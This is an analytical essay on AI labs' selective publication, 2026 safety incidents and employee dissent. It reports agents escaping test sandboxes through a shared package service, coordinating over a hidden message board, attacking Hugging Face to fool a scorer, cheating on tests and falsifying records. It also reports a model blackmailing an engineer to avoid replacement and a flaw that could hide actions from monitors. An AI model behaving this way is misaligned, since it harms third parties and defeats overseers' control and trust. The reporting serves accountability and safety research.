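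Late submission is a reasonable ground for delay, and Dean said that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her colleagues. Missing research seems a weaker reason to retract a paper, since authors can usually fix it by adding a few paragraphs. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on efficiency and bias, though it argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

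Google's other reviews that year are better evidence of selection. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, describes an extra review for research on subjects such as bias in Google's services. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft said that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and it did not mention Google's products. A favourable paper would not have received the same treatment, because reviewers hardly ever ask researchers to sound negative.

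In another case Google published the unfavourable finding, which was that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its researchers had first exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of the legal risks. Dean said that Google was not suppressing the subject as a whole, because it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. After an internal inquiry whose findings it kept private, Google promised to streamline its publication process, and Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's departure, as Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. "Stochastic Parrots" came out at an academic conference in 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers.

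### Stricter review at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

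The embargo is mostly trade secrecy, because it applied to discoveries that a rival could use. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts a separate complaint by the scientists that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, which would be selective disclosure. But they also said it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to look good would have published. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a rival that could publish weaknesses in Google's models, in which case both companies' customers would know less. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that the changes would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

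Strict publication rules can also change who works at a lab. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers say the publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal to people who care about research. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer before going public, so the rules' own effect is unknown. But if the people who most want to publish are among those who leave, reviewers will have fewer awkward papers to reject.

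### OpenAI's economists

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a Wired report from that December. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's anonymous sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as lost jobs, and that at least one other team member had left. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

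Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing crises. An executive in that position could influence the research without rejecting any papers, by affecting which questions the team took up. The team published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Such figures usually depend on users' own estimates, which METR's trial of programmers gives good reason to doubt.

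Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI had to take responsibility for the outcomes of putting AI into the world. This could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems it finds. It could also mean that researchers should wait to publish a problem until they have a solution, which would delay unfavourable findings but not favourable ones.

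Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left a year earlier and gave a milder account. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called some limits on publishing reasonable in industry and said he had helped write OpenAI's. But they had become too restrictive for him, partly because so many people now reviewed what the company said. If he is right, some papers may be stuck in slow review for reasons that have little to do with whether their findings are flattering.

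OpenAI (2026) has since announced a programme that lets selected outside economists study AI's effects with its tools and data. This could produce findings that OpenAI would not welcome, since outside economists build careers on surprising results. But OpenAI still picks the projects, partly by how well they fit its priorities, and the projects go through "review processes" that the announcement does not describe.

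Predictions of job losses can benefit an AI company. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Fortune (2026) observes that such statements may help justify AI companies' high valuations. A warning that alarms workers can also persuade investors that the product can replace expensive staff. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation. A company can therefore be selective in publishing alarming results as well as cheerful ones, so the amount of bad news it publishes is a poor measure of its honesty.

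### Candour or selection

AI companies do publish findings that make them look bad, including reports on incidents that their own agents caused. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) described a test in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the replacement was said to share its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. This embarrassed Anthropic, but it also made the model seem remarkably capable. OpenAI's system card for o3 (April 2025) reported that the model gave false answers 33% of the time on a test of questions about public figures, about twice as often as the older o1. This is better evidence of candour because false answers don't make a model more appealing to buyers.

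OpenAI's launch announcement for o3 reported that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors than with o1 on difficult real-world tasks. The system card reported that o3 did worse than o1 on a different test. Both results may be right, but a customer who read only the announcement would have learned only about the improvement. A critic who asks only whether a company published a result will miss this kind of selection, because it happens when the company chooses which results to publicize.

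Researchers can measure selective publication in medicine because American regulators require drug companies to register the trials they will use to seek approval and to submit the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 registered trials of antidepressants with the journal articles about them. Regulators judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but regulators had judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

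Turner could calculate this because he had a list of the trials. Nobody outside an AI lab has an equivalent list, so the most informative thing a lab could do is announce which tests it will run before it runs them. It could then report each result or, if it withheld one, say so and give the type of reason, such as security. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on customers knowing that a missing score exists, and this would restore that condition. Announcing tests in advance would work less well for exploratory research, where people don't know beforehand what they will test.

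Without a register, outsiders can check whether a company reports its results consistently. A company that reports the same tests for every model, including those on which the new model did worse, has little room to pick only the flattering results. Consistent reporting also makes gaps easier to see. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model, people noticed because they had come to expect one. Outsiders can also look at timing. A company that admits a fault before outsiders find it, or before customers buy, gives up more than one that confirms what a journalist already knows.

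A lab could let an outside auditor see every research paper that its staff submitted for internal review over a year. The auditor would label each finding as favourable or unfavourable to the company without knowing what the reviewers had decided, then compare approval rates and delays. A large gap would suggest selective publication, though the auditor would also have to check whether the unfavourable papers were weaker. A small gap would not rule this out, because researchers who expect a rejection may have stopped writing unfavourable papers. The auditor would also need to ask researchers, in confidence, which studies they had decided not to propose.

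## Optimism and the safety failures of 2026

People inside a lab can also lack the facts. In the summer of 2026, some OpenAI staff saw its agents misbehave in ways that the people in charge of responding did not understand. Days later, agents broke into another company's computers. David Robinson blames a culture of optimism for the way OpenAI handles such hazards. OpenAI has published a good deal about what its agents did and much less about why its staff acted as they did.

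### Three failures

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack to decide what safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 problems in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI switches off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI intends the agents to work separately and without internet access.

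The agents did share one internal service, which supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began using it to leave one another notes in May 2026, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, after agents' heavy use crashed it. On 8 July, agents in the hacking tests set up a new message board on the service and reached the internet again.

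In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days. Many of the agents had unsolvable problems, which the test's designers had included by mistake. The agents were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already obtained the hidden codes by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

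Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (2026). In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A monitor alerted staff but did not stop the run. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson cites the failure of this "kill switch" as well as the Hugging Face attack.

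### Iterative deployment and its premises

OpenAI has a reasoned case for releasing systems in steps. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company explains that it once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, so it treated weak systems with great caution and held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before.

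Robinson replies that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in The Indian Express. He argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. According to Mint, he wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and he says that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it is working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring to catch misbehaviour earlier in training, and pausing when it needs to.

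The dispute is about three premises of iterative deployment: that failures stay small, that people can undo them, and that fixing one prevents the next.

The damage to Hugging Face was fairly small for an attack by 700 agents. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI's staff did not limit the damage, because they connected the attack with their agents only a week after it had wound down. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The failure had grown from a trivial note in May asking whether anyone had a missing file. The model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, so it may have learned habits from an early failure that seemed harmless and used them later. OpenAI has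 since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI could undo most of what happened on its own systems. It rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and locked away the model that had led the attack. But some agents had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI could not undo that disclosure. None of the three failures was the irreversible loss of control that Robinson fears, so they are weak evidence about how likely that is. They do show that a company can take days to notice what its agents are doing.

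The agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, all on a small scale. Iterative deployment depends on learning from failures, which requires an accurate record of them, so a model that could falsify its records more thoroughly would undermine it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

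The events of 2026 give the least support to the idea that fixing one failure prevents the next. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take control of the package service, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. By the next day the agents had found another way out. OpenAI made much broader repairs after 20 July, but in September a model got out through a different mistake. In October METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

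In OpenAI's defence, the July fix was narrow because the people who made it did not know how the agents were cooperating. The company contained the September failure, which seems to have been much smaller. If later failures keep shrinking, the method is working, but two failures are too few to tell.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used its investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. The test therefore shows that OpenAI could catch the same attack again, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a different one.

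Robinson's demand for layered safeguards has a simple mathematical basis. If three independent controls each fail once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 30,000 agents each tried once, there would still be about a 3% chance that at least one would get through, and it might then tell the others how. The calculation holds only if the controls are independent. A flaw in a service they share could let an agent past all three. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared service of this kind, and the company now says it will use several independent controls.

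### What OpenAI's staff knew

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
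|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
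| 19 and 20 July | Another alert exposed unusual activity, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Staff may have failed to act because nobody raised the problem, because someone raised it but the right people did not hear, or because those people heard and decided that something else mattered more.

Perhaps nobody raised the problem in late May, since OpenAI does not say whether the team that saw the message board told anyone else. But a failure to report the problem cannot explain what happened on 27 June, when an alert went off and responders correctly identified what the agents were doing.

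The documents best support the explanation that the warnings did not reach the right people. Eight days after responders had identified the message board, the leaders handling the new incident did not know how significant it was. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people deciding whether to resume the tests. This resembles a hidden profile spread across departments, and is close to Diane Vaughan's findings about NASA in the years before the loss of Challenger. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on.

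The decision on 27 June could also mean that staff heard the warning but gave more weight to something else, perhaps keeping the results of a long test. Or they may have thought that agents cheating on a test was not unusual, which would be normalisation of deviance. OpenAI calls such cheating a long-standing problem that occurs in all current frontier models. The messages that responders wrote that day would probably show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

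*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by the company's employees. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not supply it because OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope. They report that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

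Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. This suggests that some objections never got a proper hearing because everyone was busy with the next launch. Fear may also have kept people quiet. By October OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, but nothing published connects fear to the missed warnings of May and June. The documents also do not show anyone with doubts giving in to pressure from colleagues, so groupthink remains unproven. Optimism could explain why the tests resumed on 7 July, but so could ignorance of what the agents had been doing.

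OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like this, the managers who launched Challenger would have had to prove that the cold was safe, instead of leaving the engineers to prove that it was dangerous. The rule still depends on people classifying an alert as severe and on equipment that can stop a run, and the September failure cast doubt on that equipment.

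### What the failures cost in time

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a separate pause in training models for release, and cites outside experts' estimate that the investigation used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after staff traced the attack to their agents. The September failure led to another pause, which ended on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves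 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", 2026).

Stopping the tests on 27 June to find out what the agents were doing might have taken a week or two. The interruption in early July lasted only a couple of days. If a proper investigation then would have prevented the attack, it would have saved OpenAI time. The earlier break-even calculation suggests the same for any serious flaw that reviewers have a fair chance of catching.

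Some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it was also preparing for Astra, whose hacking ability worried it. The safeguards add about 20% to the computing that parts of training need, and OpenAI would have needed that extra computing whenever it adopted them. The shelved release is a different kind of delay, because tests found the fault before customers had the model. It is fair evidence for people who think caution slows innovation, though a release that went wrong might have set OpenAI back further.

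The delays do not seem to have slowed OpenAI for long. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by early December it was offering newer 6.2 versions of its Astra and Sol models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that these would also be available in Grok Build, a rival's coding tool. But cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below target. The report attributes this mainly to a slow start for GPT-6.2 and does not mention the pauses. The lost weeks may have given rivals an opening, but nobody has shown this. Anthropic also had safety failures that summer and still raised about $107 billion in its November share sale, so investors did not punish every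 lab that had an accident.

### How aviation hears about near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

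1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may telephone the author for details.
3. They remove the author's name and anything else that could identify him.
4. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the regulator or others who can fix it, without revealing who reported it.
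5. They put the anonymous report in a public database, and publish lessons in a newsletter.

To encourage reporting, the regulator generally will not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for an accidental violation if he reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. It cannot measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report, but one report can reveal that a hazard exists.

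Other researchers have asked why some organisations take warnings so seriously. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which they called high-reliability organisations because they ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in "Working in Practice but Not in Theory" (1991) that such organisations cannot learn about their worst hazards by trial and error, since a single error may be disastrous. Robinson makes a similar point about AI. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The commander sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day he praised the sailor at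 a ceremony.

Berkeley's researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, much as Janis chose groups that had failed. Scott Sagan showed the danger of this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), where he found a long list of near accidents behind the excellent record of America's nuclear forces. Officials had explained some of them away. Aircraft carriers also repeat the same operations thousands of times, while a lab trains a new and less predictable model every few months. Aviation learned many of its rules from crashes. Aviation's methods can help a lab hear about warnings, but they are less useful for predicting what a new model will do.

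### Evaluators inside the labs

The labs have so far chosen to give outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

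Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. It also reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove material in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may tell the public if it thinks the cuts go too far.

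OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticizes the comparison. Banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, while he expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Examiners also answer to a regulator that can force a bank to change, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

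With a confidential reporting system, the OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May could have alerted an outside body without waiting to be asked. An evaluator would have had to find that team, or the right log among thousands, but could then have examined the agents' records directly instead of relying on one person's account. A shared reporting system could also have warned other labs. Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, so if anyone there noticed at the time, a report might have reached OpenAI before its agents got out. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because only a handful of people may know about a given training run.

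METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to question staff as well as run the models. They could then ask the people on call on 27 June why they let the test continue.

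Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors, so it would benefit from evaluators having more influence, but the events of July support the warning. The responders on 27 June had found the message board, and the tests continued. A lab could address this by agreeing in advance that certain evaluator findings will stop a run until someone outside the team approves restarting it.

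## What happens to AI employees who object

Outside evaluators need employees to tell them which logs to open and which tests went wrong. Employees decide whether to do so partly by looking at what happened to others who spoke up, and there have been many such cases at AI labs since 2024.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied useful terms for these cases in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The Nigerian railways had puzzled him because they gave poor service even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that competition had made the service worse, because the customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers had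 little reason to win them back.

An AI lab can lose its critics when they resign in protest. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a reckless project. If ten of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who know why they left and take the job anyway, only ten objectors remain, unless the resignations persuade some of the other staff. Employees who could leave but have not may have the most influence, because managers listen more carefully to complaints from someone who could soon join a rival.

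Critics who stay can become ineffective. Hirschman gave the example of officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's administration. He cited James Thomson, a former official, who described Johnson greeting one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The war continued, but the doubter could feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side. His objections were easy to ignore because, like those of an appointed devil's advocate, they had become predictable.

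Hirschman also saw that some people gain little by leaving. Unlike a customer who gives up on a bad restaurant, a researcher who quits a lab because its work might kill everyone is still exposed to the danger. She has a reason to object publicly when she leaves and to keep objecting from outside.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake that they had already earned. The agreement also forbade employees to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

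After Piper's report, Sam Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them. It also said it had never taken back anyone's equity. That is only slightly reassuring, because the threat could have kept people quiet without being carried out.

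In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked the labs to do four things:

1. Stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop using equity to punish it.
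2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body.
3. Let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. The company partly met the second by setting up an anonymous hotline and later publishing its policy on raising concerns. Its researchers often criticise AI companies on social media. It did not accept the fourth request, which would let each employee decide when her duty of confidentiality had ended. Few companies of any kind would agree to that.

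OpenAI and its staff had already disagreed about what counts as confidential. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Speaking from inside and leaving in public

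In July 2026 employees of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. It had more than 1,300 signers, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). One signer, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab staff. Such a large group is hard to punish, because a lab cannot easily dismiss hundreds of specialists at once. The rest of the staff may have disagreed with the letter, feared signing it or never seen it.

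Jacob Coxon resigned in September after working on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long public post, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions.

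Two senior colleagues backed him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan's article mentions no punishment for either man. Anthropic may have decided that punishing them would damage its reputation for caution more than their posts had.

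Most of Coxon's colleagues were apparently not surprised by his views. A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times quotes one employee's message in a group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." Members of that group knew that others shared their doubts, so pluralistic ignorance explains little of their earlier public silence. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. After Coxon's post, employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publicly voiced their fears, much as one ally in Asch's experiments made it easier for participants to contradict the group.

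Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the same. Coxon may have sped up both announcements, but the attack on Hugging Face had already given the two men a reason to make them. Coxon's resignation also left his side with one fewer insider. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week, encouraged people who were staying to ask "how to use your leverage".

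### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, and Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper on the subject. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets staff check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs may perform better by doing more of this reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

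According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company began looking for a leak after a September article described a design of this kind in OpenAI's model Astra. It suspected the three of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

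The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and were told different things. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's inbox, which she had been given for recruiting and had twice asked the IT staff to remove. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

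On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source of the article and wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, publishing this letter might have cost them their vested equity.

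OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed by Financial Express. They said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond the matters in the letter. They stressed that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and they agreed with the letter about readable reasoning. OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but had published no details by late October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

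OpenAI had good reason to protect its model designs, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Anthropic withholds its designs from METR too. Disappearing messages make it hard for an investigator to establish what someone sent, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence against former employees. Many other people at OpenAI had criticised the company in public and kept their jobs.

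OpenAI has asked the public to accept a charge that nobody outside can check and that the accused say they cannot answer because they don't know what it is. The rules also seem to have been unclear. Staff were working out procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as they went, and according to the letter, Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni considered an innocent explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

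Both accounts could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that many others also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against people who had annoyed it. An independent reviewer could test this by comparing their treatment with that of other employees who messaged outsiders privately, but neither side has published such a comparison.

The effect on remaining staff depends on what they believe about OpenAI's motives, whatever those motives were. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented, though legal caution could explain this as well as fear could. The evaluators could learn more by recording how often staff approach them unprompted. OpenAI did sign contracts with outside assessors in November, as the letter had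 requested. Twenty House Democrats have also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

### Whether dissent changed company policy

Curi reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman also cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to the political group Leading the Future, which some researchers had criticised.

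An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's policy positions to how fast its technology is advancing. This could explain its support for audits, but the cancelled donation looks more like a response to criticism. Brockman may have been responding to voters and journalists as much as to his own staff, though, since AI had become unpopular and an election was weeks away. Executives elsewhere had also concluded that some regulation was inevitable and were trying to shape it.

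If the researchers did have this influence, it was probably because they are scarce. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, who can change employers quickly. In January 2026 several key employees of the start-up Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI within about a week, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) describe in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. In Hirschman's terms, researchers can credibly threaten exit, which strengthens their voice.

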